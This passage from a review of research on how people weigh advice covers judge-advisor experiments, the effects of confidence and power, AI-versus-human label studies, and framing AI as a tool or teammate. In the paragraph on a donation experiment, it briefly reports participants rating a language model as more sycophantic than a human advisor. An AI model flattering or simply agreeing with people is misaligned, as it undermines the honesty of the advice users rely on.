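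Committing money in advance can strengthen the effect of an advisor's expertise. *Improving judgement with prepaid expert advice* (Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal, 2004) found in an experiment that judges who committed money to an advisor before the advice arrived used expert advice more and made more accurate estimates. Committing money for a novice's advice had no such effect, so people weren't simply trying to get their money's worth.

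Outside the laboratory, people often learn how skilled an advisor is from the advice itself. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisors' reputations form in this way. Three studies measured how much weight judges gave to advice, and a fourth measured how much they would pay for it. Judges responded to the quality of the advice but discounted both good and poor advice. They formed opinions of their advisors quickly, and advisors lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

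Bailey and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to risk aversion, with judges giving more weight to the harm that an average advisor's bad advice might do than to the benefit of the same advisor's good advice. Probability may also contribute. If a good advisor makes a gross error on 5% of questions and a poor one on 40%, and a judge initially thinks the two are equally likely, then after one gross error the advisor is eight times as likely to be poor as good (0.40/0.05). After one reasonable answer, the advisor is only about 1.6 times as likely to be good as poor (0.95/0.60), because poor advisors also give reasonable answers most of the time. It would take five reasonable answers to outweigh one gross error, so even a judge with no aversion to risk would lower their opinion of an advisor faster than they would raise it.

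Judges can learn this way only if they can recognise an error. Outcome feedback makes errors easy to recognise, but judges can spot some without it. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, cite earlier evidence that people can tell very good advice from very bad advice without information about its quality, probably because very bad advice is implausible. Someone who knows that Germany is about 900 km from north to south can reject an estimate of 3,000 km whatever the advisor's title. This ability to discriminate between good and bad advice presumably fails when the errors look reasonable.

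Across three experiments, Schultze and colleagues also found that receiving advice made people's *first* answers to later questions more accurate, particularly when the advice was good. This happened even when people weren't told how accurate the advisor was. The weight on advice doesn't measure this benefit, so people who barely move toward each piece of advice may still be learning from it. In one of the experiments, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals and received advice from one fixed advisor, from a new advisor each time or from nobody. The advisors were earlier participants, whose estimates were off by 43% on average, compared with 64% for the students during practice.

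Some cues to expertise have little to do with knowledge. Studies reviewed by Kämmer and colleagues found that advisors seem more expert when they use abstract language or give precise numbers, such as putting the length of the river Po at 366 km instead of 400. The river is about 650 km long, so the rounder estimate is closer. The review also reports a consistent link between how expert advisors seem and how much people use their advice. Anyone can adopt abstract language or add digits, so these habits become poor evidence of expertise once advisors know that they persuade.

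Experience doesn't always correct a favourable first impression quickly. In a forecasting experiment by Leong and Zaki, described by Kämmer and colleagues, participants repeatedly predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. They initially overestimated their advisors' expertise and were slow to revise their views, so they relied on the advisors more than the record justified. This fits poorly with the idea that reputations are easily lost. A wrong stock prediction may damage an advisor's reputation less than an absurd estimate of a date, since good forecasters also get many predictions wrong.

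### Confidence and the risk of exposure

When people don't know an advisor's track record, the advisor's confidence is often the best evidence they have. *Trust is a two way street* summarizes earlier work showing that people take high confidence as a sign that advice is more likely to be accurate. Psychologists call this shortcut the *confidence heuristic*.

One experiment compared five things that might lead a judge to adopt an expert's answer: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Judges matched the advisor's answer more often when they trusted the advisor more and when the advisor was more confident, but only confidence remained as a predictor in a stepwise regression. This method adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction.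 It tends to drop a predictor that overlaps with a stronger one, so trust may have mattered too. More worryingly, the advisor's accuracy did not significantly predict whether judges matched the answer.

Other research has found confidence less important. Bonaccio and Dalal (2010), in *Evaluating advisors*, showed people descriptions of advisors who differed in expertise, confidence, intentions and whether anyone else was available to ask. Expertise and good intentions contributed most to favourable evaluations, whether participants had all this information or only some of it. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because these participants evaluated advisors from a list of their qualities, and an evaluation is closer to trust than to reliance. Someone who values expertise above confidence may still follow a confident advisor when making a decision.

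Following confident advisors can be reasonable. Kämmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which some advisors had complete information about a gamble and others knew it only from experience. The fully informed advisors sounded more confident, and judges followed them more. Confidence also seems to persuade people more about facts than about matters of taste, as one would expect if they treat it as a sign of knowledge. The heuristic fails when an advisor's confidence comes from temperament or a wish to persuade.

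Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), summarised in a review by Kämmer and colleagues, found that people judged advisors less credible if the advisors had expressed great confidence and then turned out to be wrong. Another study in the review found that people don't dislike advisors just for admitting uncertainty. These results suggest that advisors whose answers will be checked have little to gain from overstating their confidence.

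A judge usually needs to see more than one error to identify an overconfident advisor, since even an advisor whose 95% confidence is justified will be wrong one time in 20. The judge has to learn the right answers, remember how sure the advisor was and see enough cases to tell overconfidence from bad luck. Suppose an advisor always claims to be 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time. A judge comparing those two rates would need roughly nine answers on average before the evidence favoured the lower one by 20 to 1. If the advisor were right 90% of the time, the judge would need roughly 145. People can therefore catch gross overconfidence fairly quickly, but mild overconfidence could go unnoticed for much longer, even with perfect feedback and a perfect memory.

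Many experiments on advice don't let participants check whether an advisor's confidence is justified. The students in Yaniv's experiment never saw the correct dates, and a different advisor answered each question, so overconfidence could not damage an advisor's reputation. Such experiments show how persuasive confidence is before people can test it.

### Rank and the judge's own power

Very few experiments with human advisors separate rank from expertise, for example by assigning seniority at random. A senior physician usually knows more than a junior one, so a person who follows the senior physician may be deferring to rank or making a sound guess about accuracy. Bailey and colleagues did not code the advisor's rank, and they name the authority of advice-givers as a subject for future research. The nearest evidence in Kämmer and colleagues is a finding by Önkal and colleagues that perceived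 expertise depends on both an advisor's status and the advisor's past performance. Status in that case works by making the advisor seem more expert, so the finding does not show whether people would defer to rank that implies no skill.

Researchers have much more often varied how powerful the *judge* feels. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies, two of which manipulated power experimentally. In the first experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. One group then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a second about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw a peer's estimates, which were actually the correct values rounded to the nearest dollar, and answered again.

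Participants who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking power and 0.26 for the control group. The high-power group was also more confident in its first estimates, though these were no more accurate than the other groups'. Because the control group's weight was close to the low-power group's, feeling powerful seems to have reduced advice-taking, with little sign that feeling powerless increased it. All three groups gave the advice far too little weight, since it was almost exactly right and the best weight was close to 1.

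The second experiment used advice of realistic quality to test whether this makes powerful people less accurate. The 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities and saw the answers of a randomly chosen earlier participant. The high-power group again gave the advice less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Its final answers were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but the difference could fairly easily be due to chance (p = 0.086). There was stronger evidence that the low-power group came closer to the accuracy it would have reached by always averaging its answers with the advisor's.

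See and colleagues argue that power makes people take less advice because it raises their confidence in their own judgment. Their data only partly support this. Controlling for confidence reduced the effect of power by nearly half in the tuition experiment but by only about an eighth in the coin experiment, so most of the effect there had some other source.

The other two studies measured power without changing it. In a survey, 208 incoming business students, most of them still in full-time jobs, rated their power at work, and their co-workers rated how much they took other people's views into account. The simple correlation between the two ratings was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. People who reported more power got slightly lower ratings for taking advice only after the analysis controlled for factors such as how good a leader their co-workers thought they were. Co-workers who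 saw someone as a good leader also tended to see that person as open to advice (a correlation of 0.57), so if managers believe that taking advice looks weak, they may be mistaken.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, also report that feeling powerful leads people to discount advice, and add that they discount experts and novices equally. If that is right, power also keeps people from using descriptions of advisors' expertise to judge how much to defer to each one. Tost and colleagues attribute this partly to competitiveness. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative toward their advisors, the participants again gave experts more weight than novices.

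It is uncertain how general the effect of power is. Kämmer and colleagues note that a later attempt to replicate it found the effect only for advice that judges had explicitly turned down and then received anyway. In another study they cite, managers who saw their power as a responsibility took more advice than managers who saw it as an opportunity. Deciding in a group has a similar effect to power. Several studies found that groups discount an advisor's estimates more than individuals do, perhaps because the members have already persuaded one another to agree.

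These findings make the effect of an advisor's status harder to predict, because the judge's own standing matters too. The experiments on power used peers as advisors or contrasted experts with novices, so they don't show how a judge who feels powerful responds to an advisor of higher rank.

### What anonymous numerical tasks can show

Most of this evidence comes from people alone at a computer, estimating numbers with advice from a stranger. Judge and advisor communicated by computer in 111 of the 129 data sets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, and met face to face in only two. Such experiments are good at isolating beliefs about accuracy. The experimenter knows the true answer and can give every judge the same advice, and judges have nothing to gain socially by pleasing an advisor known only as "K". If they give more weight to a supposed expert, it is probably because they expect the expert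 to be right.

The same anonymity makes these experiments a poor test of social deference and shifted responsibility. At work, people usually know their advisors and will have to deal with them again, and a colleague whose advice is ignored may take offence. Kämmer and colleagues describe research in which an advisor's disclosure of a conflict of interest, such as a commission on the recommended product, sometimes made people *more* likely to follow the biased advice, because they feared that refusing would signal distrust. Judges in anonymous experiments have no relationship to protect, so the laboratory probably understates how much people defer to advisors they know. But people at work may also ask for less advice, because they worry about seeming incompetent. Kämmer and colleagues found that field studies in organisations focus on whom managers ask for advice, and that it is hard to measure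 how much of it they use, so it isn't yet clear how these pressures balance out.

Short experiments also give relationships no time to develop. In one study, participants met repeatedly and took turns as judge and advisor, and they gave each other's estimates more weight over time. They might have been reciprocating, listening more to a partner who had listened to them.

Egocentric discounting may depend on asking people for numbers. Kämmer and colleagues found weaker evidence for it when people choose between options, as in betting games or multiple-choice maths problems, and Leong and Zaki's stock forecasters, who predicted only "up" or "down", relied on their advisors too much. The review does not establish why, but one possible reason is that judges can acknowledge an advisor by slightly adjusting a numerical estimate, whereas with only two options they must accept or reject the advice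 outright. Many experiments with AI advisors ask for this kind of choice, so the average weight of 0.39 is a poor guide to how often participants will accept the AI's answer.

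## Experiments that change only the advisor's label: AI or human, expert or novice

In the pooled experiments, human advisors with impressive descriptions may have persuaded people by the description alone, or they may also have given better advice. Experiments that show everyone the same advice and change only its label can separate these explanations.

A weakness of this design is that a label can suggest several things at once. "Algorithm" may suggest accuracy, a large body of data or freedom from fatigue, while "another participant" may suggest a bored stranger. The result also depends on which human the experimenter picks for the comparison. Much of a long dispute among researchers depends on that choice. Some hold that people give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to equally good advice from a person (*algorithm aversion*), and others hold that people give it more (*algorithm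 appreciation*).

### An early result in favour of algorithms

People have long been thought to resist advice from algorithms. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical formulas predict better than human experts, and the experts met his findings with disbelief. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested the belief in this resistance directly in *Algorithm appreciation*. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. The advice was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study, so the experimenters could truthfully describe it in two ways. One group read that it was the average estimate of past participants, and gave the advice a weight of 0.30. The other group read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates, and gave it a weight of 0.45.

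The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of pop songs (a weight of 0.37 for advice labeled as an algorithm's, 0.21 for advice labeled as other people's) and when they predicted how one stranger would rate another as a date (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected people to give the advice 0.14 more weight when it was labeled as human, but people gave it about 0.12 less.

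Of the three experiments, the weight-guessing one probably best isolates the effect of the label. Its two descriptions meant the same thing, since averaging is a simple algorithm, so the gap must come from what people associate with the word "algorithm". In the song experiment, participants read only that "an algorithm" had made the estimate, so they could have imagined a model with access to sales figures, which would deserve more weight than the guesses of 275 strangers.

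People gave the advice too little weight under either label. The advice was an average of hundreds of guesses, which usually has a much smaller error than one person's guess, so the best weight was well above a half. The algorithm label made people more accurate because it led them to give good advice more weight. The same label would have made them less accurate if the advice had been bad, but none of these three experiments included bad advice.

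The preference weakened in two situations. One was a choice between the algorithm's estimate and the participant's own, instead of another participant's. Logg and colleagues point out that many studies cited as evidence of aversion had offered people exactly this choice, and someone who keeps their own answer may simply be overrating themselves. (The best-known of these studies, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, showed something narrower, that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.)

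The other situation involved 70 national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports that these professionals gave advice a weight of between 0.15 and 0.30, even on tasks outside their expertise. This looks more like a general reluctance to take advice, similar to that of people who feel powerful, than a dislike of algorithms.

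### Producing both results with different descriptions

The human advisors in Logg and colleagues' experiments were always ordinary participants, and Hou and Jung suspected that this explained the result. They reviewed the descriptions used in earlier experiments and found that studies reporting aversion had usually compared the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while studies reporting appreciation had usually compared it with other participants. In most of the experiments by Bigman and Gray that they reviewed, people preferred a human to make moral decisions. The preference reversed when the doctor had a success rate of 75% and the computer system one of 95%.

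Hou and Jung's first two experiments tested this pattern by changing only the descriptions of the advisors, while keeping the questions and the method of generating advice the same. An AI had more influence than a fellow online worker in one experiment, and a group of experts had more influence than an algorithm in the other. Each time, the more influential advisor was also rated as more expert. On a scale from 3 to 21, the AI was rated 15.4 and the worker 12.4, while the experts were rated 16.6 and the algorithm 13.2. The results did not clearly differ between questions of fact, such as the length of a line, and questions of opinion, such as which of two paintings most people would find more creative.

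These two experiments changed both descriptions at once, so they can't show which description mattered more. A third experiment gives some idea. Each participant received advice from one of three humans and one of three machines, and the advice was again the participant's own answer shifted by a few points.

| Description of the advisor | Weight on advice |
|---|---|
| A group of experienced experts | 0.69 |
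| An AI that outscored most earlier participants | 0.61 |
| A computer picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| An algorithm built from online workers' answers | 0.51 |
| A person picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| An online worker who outscored most earlier participants | 0.41 |

On average, the human advisors (0.52) and the machine advisors (0.56) had about the same influence. Comparing only the AI with the online worker would have shown appreciation, while comparing only the algorithm with the experts would have shown aversion. Influence differed by up to 0.28 among the three humans but by only 0.10 among the three machines, so the result seems to depend mainly on which human the machine is compared with.

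The experts' lead of 0.25 over the randomly picked person also bears on the question the pooled experiments left open. Neither advisor's answers contained any information, so a label can produce a large gap without any difference in advice quality. Pálfi and colleagues cite a similar finding from Harvey and Fischer, whose judges gave identical advice more weight when it came from a more experienced advisor.

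The samples were small, however. Hou and Jung recruited 648 people for the three experiments but kept the data of only 212, because many failed an attention check or seemed to drag the slider at random. In the third experiment, after a correction for the number of comparisons, the experts' lead over the two ordinary humans was the only reliable difference, so no human advisor differed reliably from any machine.

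Competence may not explain everything either. The online worker who had outscored most participants got no more weight than a person picked at random, although the AI with the same record did well. In a stock-forecasting study by Önkal and colleagues, participants were told that both the "financial expert" and the "statistical model" made good predictions, but still gave the expert more weight. Hou and Jung answer that the label itself implies a level of skill, whatever description follows it. They may be right, but this makes their account hard to refute, because a researcher can attribute any difference between two labels to competence unless someone has separately measured how good people expect each advisor to be.

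### Whether to use the advice, and how far to move

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, measured those expectations. Participants answered 32 questions on one of four topics: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person with a given background earned at least $50,000 a year. They answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. Then they saw advice next to a small icon of either a person or a computer, and answered again. The advice was the average of about 50 people's answers, and everyone read that its source was 80% accurate.

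Participants thought an AI would do better than the average person on paintings, cities and incomes, and worse on sarcasm. The share of answers they changed was consistent with these beliefs.

| Task | Answers changed, AI label | Answers changed, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 46.0% | 11.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Cities | 54.5% | 48.2% | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
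| Incomes | 47.5% | 41.8% | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

The label had no detectable effect on how far people changed their answers once they had decided to change them. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people first decide whether to use advice and then how far to follow it, and that the source affects only the first decision. If so, the average weight on advice in Logg and colleagues' results probably rose from 0.30 to 0.45 because more people used the advice at all, although Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks had only two possible answers and Logg and colleagues' participants gave numbers.

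The evidence that prior beliefs drive the first stage is weaker than the table suggests. Most participants stated their beliefs after finishing the task, when the advice could already have changed them. A small group who answered both before and after showed no systematic shift, which somewhat eases this concern. The link between belief and use was present in Britain but less than half as strong in Asia, where it could have been due to chance. When the experimenters repeated the painting task and described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate, the link disappeared in one case and reversed in the other.

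### Harder questions

Task difficulty affects how much weight people give to advice in general, and it may also affect the label's influence. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people across three experiments how many people were in a photograph. They attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to "the average guess of 5000 other people". A crowd of 5,000 is a much stronger human advisor than one stranger, at least for participants who understand how much averaging reduces error.

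In the first experiment, the advice was always exactly right. Labeling it as an algorithm's rather than a crowd's raised the weight people gave it by about 0.11 on easy questions and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, each person saw both labels, and the algorithm had a clear advantage only on hard questions. The label's extra effect on hard questions was between 0.035 and 0.038 in all three experiments. This is small compared with the effect of difficulty itself, which raised the weight on the crowd's advice by about 0.13 in the first experiment.

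Several explanations are possible. People may reasonably think that software loses less accuracy than people do when a photograph is crowded. They may also want to save effort. Participants who saw the algorithm label spent less time on their own first answers than the others did and were more confident in them, although the two groups had been alike on the opening question. The difference in time barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so it is only weak evidence that an advisor's status makes people work less on their own judgment.

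Other studies of task difficulty got different results. Bogert and colleagues note that Logg and colleagues found difficulty had no effect on algorithm appreciation, and that another experiment found people relied less on algorithms as tasks got harder. Machines seem well suited to counting heads, but for other hard questions, such as those about human motives, people might turn to a human instead, as Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants did for sarcasm.

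### Describing the algorithm differently

An organisation usually can't present its AI as a person, but it can choose how to describe it. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, tested this with almost 1,500 people who estimated prices with an algorithm's help. People used the advice more when they were told that the algorithm also incorporated human expertise. This description had the largest effect on people with fixed pay. People whose pay depended on accuracy or on beating other participants spent longer on the task and relied on the algorithm more.

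This finding is evidence against the idea that people follow algorithms mainly to avoid work, because the people with the most reason to make an effort followed the algorithm more. It also suggests that a flattering description matters most when little depends on the answer. Alternatively, people on performance pay may have already relied on the algorithm so much that the description couldn't increase their reliance as much.

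Human involvement may also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, concludes that clients benefited from human involvement in an AI-based service mostly because it made the advice more emotionally appealing.

Pálfi and colleagues tested a more factual description on 157 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK. Each GP read descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients and, for each one, estimated how many in 100 people like that patient would have colorectal cancer. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and could revise their own. Half had first read that researchers derived the calculator from the records of 2.5 million patients, and that in a later test it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time.

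The description made almost no difference. The GPs moved their estimates by about 10 percentage points on average, and those who had read the description moved only 0.4 points further (95% interval −1.2 to 1.9), after adjusting for the initial gap between the GP's estimate and the calculator's. Without that adjustment, the difference was 1.4 points, which could still be chance (p = 0.07). A large effect is therefore unlikely. The GPs who had not read the description also knew that the figures came from an algorithm, and a doctor invited to test a cancer calculator probably assumes that it works.

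The GPs relied heavily on the calculator with or without the description. Their average weight of 0.54 on its advice is among the highest in this literature. They kept their own estimate in 29% of cases, adopted the calculator's in 27%, and settled near the midpoint between the two in only 12%. Here, too, much of the variation was in whether they used the advice at all.

The GPs also kept following the advice when it was far from their own estimate. For each additional point between the two estimates, they moved about two thirds of a point further, and only slightly less at large distances. Yaniv and Milyavsky's students, by contrast, had largely ignored distant opinions. Pálfi and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which experienced GPs said they ignored a cancer calculator when they disagreed with its result. Those were different doctors, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious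 about professionals' own accounts of how they use advice. Pálfi and colleagues' experiment had no human advisor, so it doesn't show whether the GPs would have followed a colleague's advice as much.

Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 37 dermatologists whether photographed skin lesions needed a biopsy, and gave them advice from a real AI model, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers under the AI label and 29.8% under the human label, and their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% in both groups. With fewer than 20 people per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed the six-point difference that appeared among lay people. The result agrees with the much larger chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which the AI label lowered radiologists' ratings of the advice without detectably changing their diagnoses. In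 both experiments, the physicians had never met the human advisor, and a label that named a trusted colleague might have had more effect.

### Preferring a human and following the AI

The X-ray experiment showed a gap between what physicians thought of advice and what they did with it. Musso and Kappes (2023) found a similar gap among people investing money. In two early experiments, they asked participants which kind of advisor they preferred, then had them play an investment game for real money with advice from either an AI or a human. One experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the other had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

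*Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a journal article by two psychologists that covers three experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a human. Participants then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned AI or human advisor, and could change the amount. The AI's recommendations changed their investments about as much as the human's did. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human advisor, but they were no less influenced by the AI.

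Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the quality of a particular recommendation. Someone might object to AI's effect on jobs, for instance, and still find its advice on a bond sensible. This would explain why people's answers to a question about advisors in general predict so poorly what they do with one piece of advice. Antipov gives no figures for the weights, though, so "about as much" could still mean a modest difference.

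An average over all recommendations may also hide differences between them. In an investment experiment from Roberts's dissertation, 384 participants gave more weight to advice labeled as human, but only when it was to invest less than they had planned. A human label may make advice to be cautious more persuasive. Roberts had not predicted this pattern, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

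A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Musso and Kappes. It finds that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but rate AI advice just as highly when they only evaluate it. For example, people are more likely to adopt a health plan from a human because they trust the source and expect empathy. Empathy matters less in a financial decision with a measurable return. The human advisor in a health scenario is also likely to be a professional, and Hou and Jung's results suggest that people would usually favour a professional over an unspecified AI. The two findings may therefore differ because the decisions and the human advisors differed. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that stated preferences never carry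 over into behaviour.

The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* is hard to fit into this debate because it compared real conversations, in which the advice differed along with the advisor. Participants rated the language model as more rational and convincing than the human advisor, and also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter them and agree. The models gave more facts than the humans did and justified their recommendations more often. Any of these differences could have produced the higher ratings. Label experiments are less realistic because they keep the content constant, so they show how people treat an AI whose advice reads exactly like a human's.

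### Whether a label helps people reject wrong advice

Most of these experiments can show whether a label changes how readily people follow advice, but not whether it changes how well they tell good advice from bad, because the advice did not vary in the way needed to test this. Logg and colleagues' advice on a man's weight was nearly perfect, Hou and Jung's advice contained no information, and Musso and Kappes did not examine whether their investment advice was good.

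Bogert and colleagues' third experiment is an exception. Half of the advice was exactly right and half was twice the true number. On easy questions, participants gave the bad advice about 0.11 less weight than the good advice when it was labeled as the crowd's, and more than 0.14 less when it was labeled as the algorithm's. Bogert and colleagues interpret this as a harsher penalty for algorithms that err. The wider gap might even look like participants were better at telling good advice from bad when the label was an algorithm.

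The benefit is doubtful for two reasons. First, the additional gap is 0.035, with an interval from almost zero to 0.07, so it could be trivial. Second, the coefficients imply that the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave to both good and bad advice, though it raised the weight on bad advice less. Suppose a photograph shows 100 people, a participant correctly answers 100, and the advice is 200. Every additional 0.05 of weight on the advice adds five people to the participant's error, so the algorithm label would leave this participant less accurate than the crowd label would, even though it increased the penalty for bad advice.

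The gap may also have widened because the label led people to give all advice proportionally more weight. If they multiplied every weight by, say, 1.2, the difference between their weights on good and bad advice would grow by a fifth, even if they were no better at recognising errors. People may also have given the bad advice less weight because it was usually further from their own first answers, whatever they thought of its source.

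Vodrahalli and colleagues' accuracy figures mostly look like the result of a change in how ready people were to use the advice. On paintings, the advice was right 77% of the time and participants alone 66% of the time, so a label that made them use it more should have improved their answers, and it did. The sarcasm task fits this explanation less well, because people changed fewer answers under the AI label but gained just as much accuracy. The accuracy gain per changed answer was higher under the AI label in all four tasks. This could mean that people chose better when to follow an AI. It could also mean that more of their changes crossed the midpoint of the slider, since a move from "fairly sure" to "very sure" counts as a changed answer but can't make a wrong answer right. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test the difference in gain per changed answer, so it remains only a possibility.

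A stronger test would give people right and wrong advice on yes-or-no questions under both labels and compare how often they accept each kind. The chest X-ray experiment comes closest, and wrong advice misled physicians in it under both labels. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is too few to detect a small improvement in catching errors under the AI label, though a large one would probably have shown up.

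## Experiments that present AI as a tool, a teammate or an authority

Some technology companies, including Google and Asana, have launched what they call AI teammates. Researchers are still debating whether people should see AI as a teammate, for instance in the essays collected in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). Some experiments on role framing asked people how much they trusted an AI, or whether they accepted it, meaning they found it useful and intended to use it. Others recorded whether people followed its answers.

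### Calling an AI a teammate

*What's in a Name?* (2026) reports two experiments on acceptance and trust. Students read about a newcomer joining a workplace team, then rated the newcomer. They never worked with an AI. The researchers expected a role label to affect acceptance and trust through mind attribution, which they divided into *agency* (the capacity to plan, set goals and act on reasons) and *conscious experience* (the capacity for feelings and sensations).

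In the first experiment, 485 students read about either a human or an AI, introduced as a "teammate" or as "support". Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label had no detectable effect on ratings of the AI's conscious experience, or on any rating of the human, who scored much higher under both labels.

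The second experiment, with 505 students, used a sharper contrast, "tool" against "teammate", and the newcomer was always an AI. Students rated the AI higher on both agency and conscious experience when it was labeled a teammate, and those who saw more agency in it also found it more acceptable. The researchers then split the label's effect on acceptance into a part that operated through perceived agency and a part that remained when they held mind attribution constant. The table gives both parts and their sum in rating points.

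| Rating of the AI | Effect through agency | Remaining effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intention to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums leave out any effect through conscious experience, but they still suggest that the teammate label did not make the AI more acceptable overall and may have made it slightly less acceptable. For two of the three ratings, the simple relationship between label and acceptance was too weak to distinguish from zero.

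The researchers suggest that the word "teammate" may also make people fear for their jobs, or may conflict with how they see the AI. Either effect could lower acceptance even as attributing a mind to the AI raises it.

Holding mind attribution constant could also make the "teammate" label look harmful when it isn't. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but students formed their own views of the AI's mind. A student who read "tool" and still saw a lot of agency in the AI was probably keener on AI from the start than one who gave the same rating after reading "teammate", so the analysis mixes the label's effect with that of earlier enthusiasm. Comparing the two groups without this adjustment avoids the problem, but it provides no evidence that the "teammate" label helps.

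The remaining negative effect also did not appear consistently when "teammate" was compared with "support". The researchers recommend words like "support" or "assistant" as a compromise that may bring some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. That advice goes beyond their experiments, neither of which compared "support" with "tool".

People who work with a real system may respond differently. In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate with Large Language Models* (Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues, 2025), 778 people worked online with a commercial language model on a task that required real-time interaction. The study presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. The teammate group trusted it more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. Participants' previous experience with AI also predicted what they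 thought of their AI teammate.

The result may be more favourable partly because a fluent language model behaves enough like a colleague to make the label believable, whereas a student reading a short description has only the label to judge by. But a 2023 study led by Flathmann, which *What's in a Name?* cites, found that calling an AI a teammate could make people uncomfortable, so the effect may depend on the task or the system. The findings on trust and friendly tone also don't show whether the teammate group followed the model's suggestions more often, or followed more of its mistaken ones.

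### Being told that an AI is a teammate and believing it

*What's in a Name?* separates *role presentation*, how an organisation describes an AI, from *role perception*, how people see it. To study perception, the researchers surveyed 751 American employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Each chose one AI system and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate.

Employees who saw their AI as more of a teammate attributed more of a mind to it and tended to accept and trust it more. But they may have come to see it as a teammate because it had been useful to them, and being told by management that the AI is a teammate would not reproduce that experience. The survey therefore doesn't show that employers should start calling their AI a teammate.

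Announcing an AI's role may not even change how people see it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein, Zimber and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine a working day in recruitment or research. Of the 217 participants they kept, about 150 read about an AI presented as either a tool or a teammate, and the rest read about a human assistant. The researchers measured trust and team cohesion (the sense of belonging together as a team), but not reliance.

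Hoffmann and colleagues' descriptions had almost no effect on how participants saw the AI. On a scale from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate), readers of the teammate version placed it at 31 on average and readers of the tool version at 28. Agreement that the AI was a teammate averaged 2.68 out of 5 in one group and 2.56 in the other, though with samples this small the true gap could be as large as about 0.4 points. Both groups thought of the AI mainly as a tool. The researchers suggest that the descriptions may have been too similar, or that participants already had firm ideas about what AI is.

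Hoffmann and colleagues also compared participants by how they personally saw the AI. Those who saw it as a teammate felt much more cohesion with it, with a correlation of 0.80. But the two questionnaires included similar statements, such as "The AI and I together form a social unit" in one and "I have a good relationship with the AI" in the other. The researchers acknowledge that the scales may partly measure the same attitude. The analysis was also exploratory, since they had registered different hypotheses before collecting the data.

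When a role label has no effect on reliance, participants may have believed the label but ignored it when deciding, or they may never have believed it. Researchers can tell which happened only by checking how participants saw the AI.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, made that check and also measured how much people relied on right and wrong answers. They produced three videos, each under five minutes, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by its physical causes, its purpose or intentions. The *machine* video explained how language models generate text, the *tool* video covered the tasks they suit, and the *companion* video described them as potential social partners. All three had the same narrator, introduction,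 conclusion and short explanation of how models learn from data.

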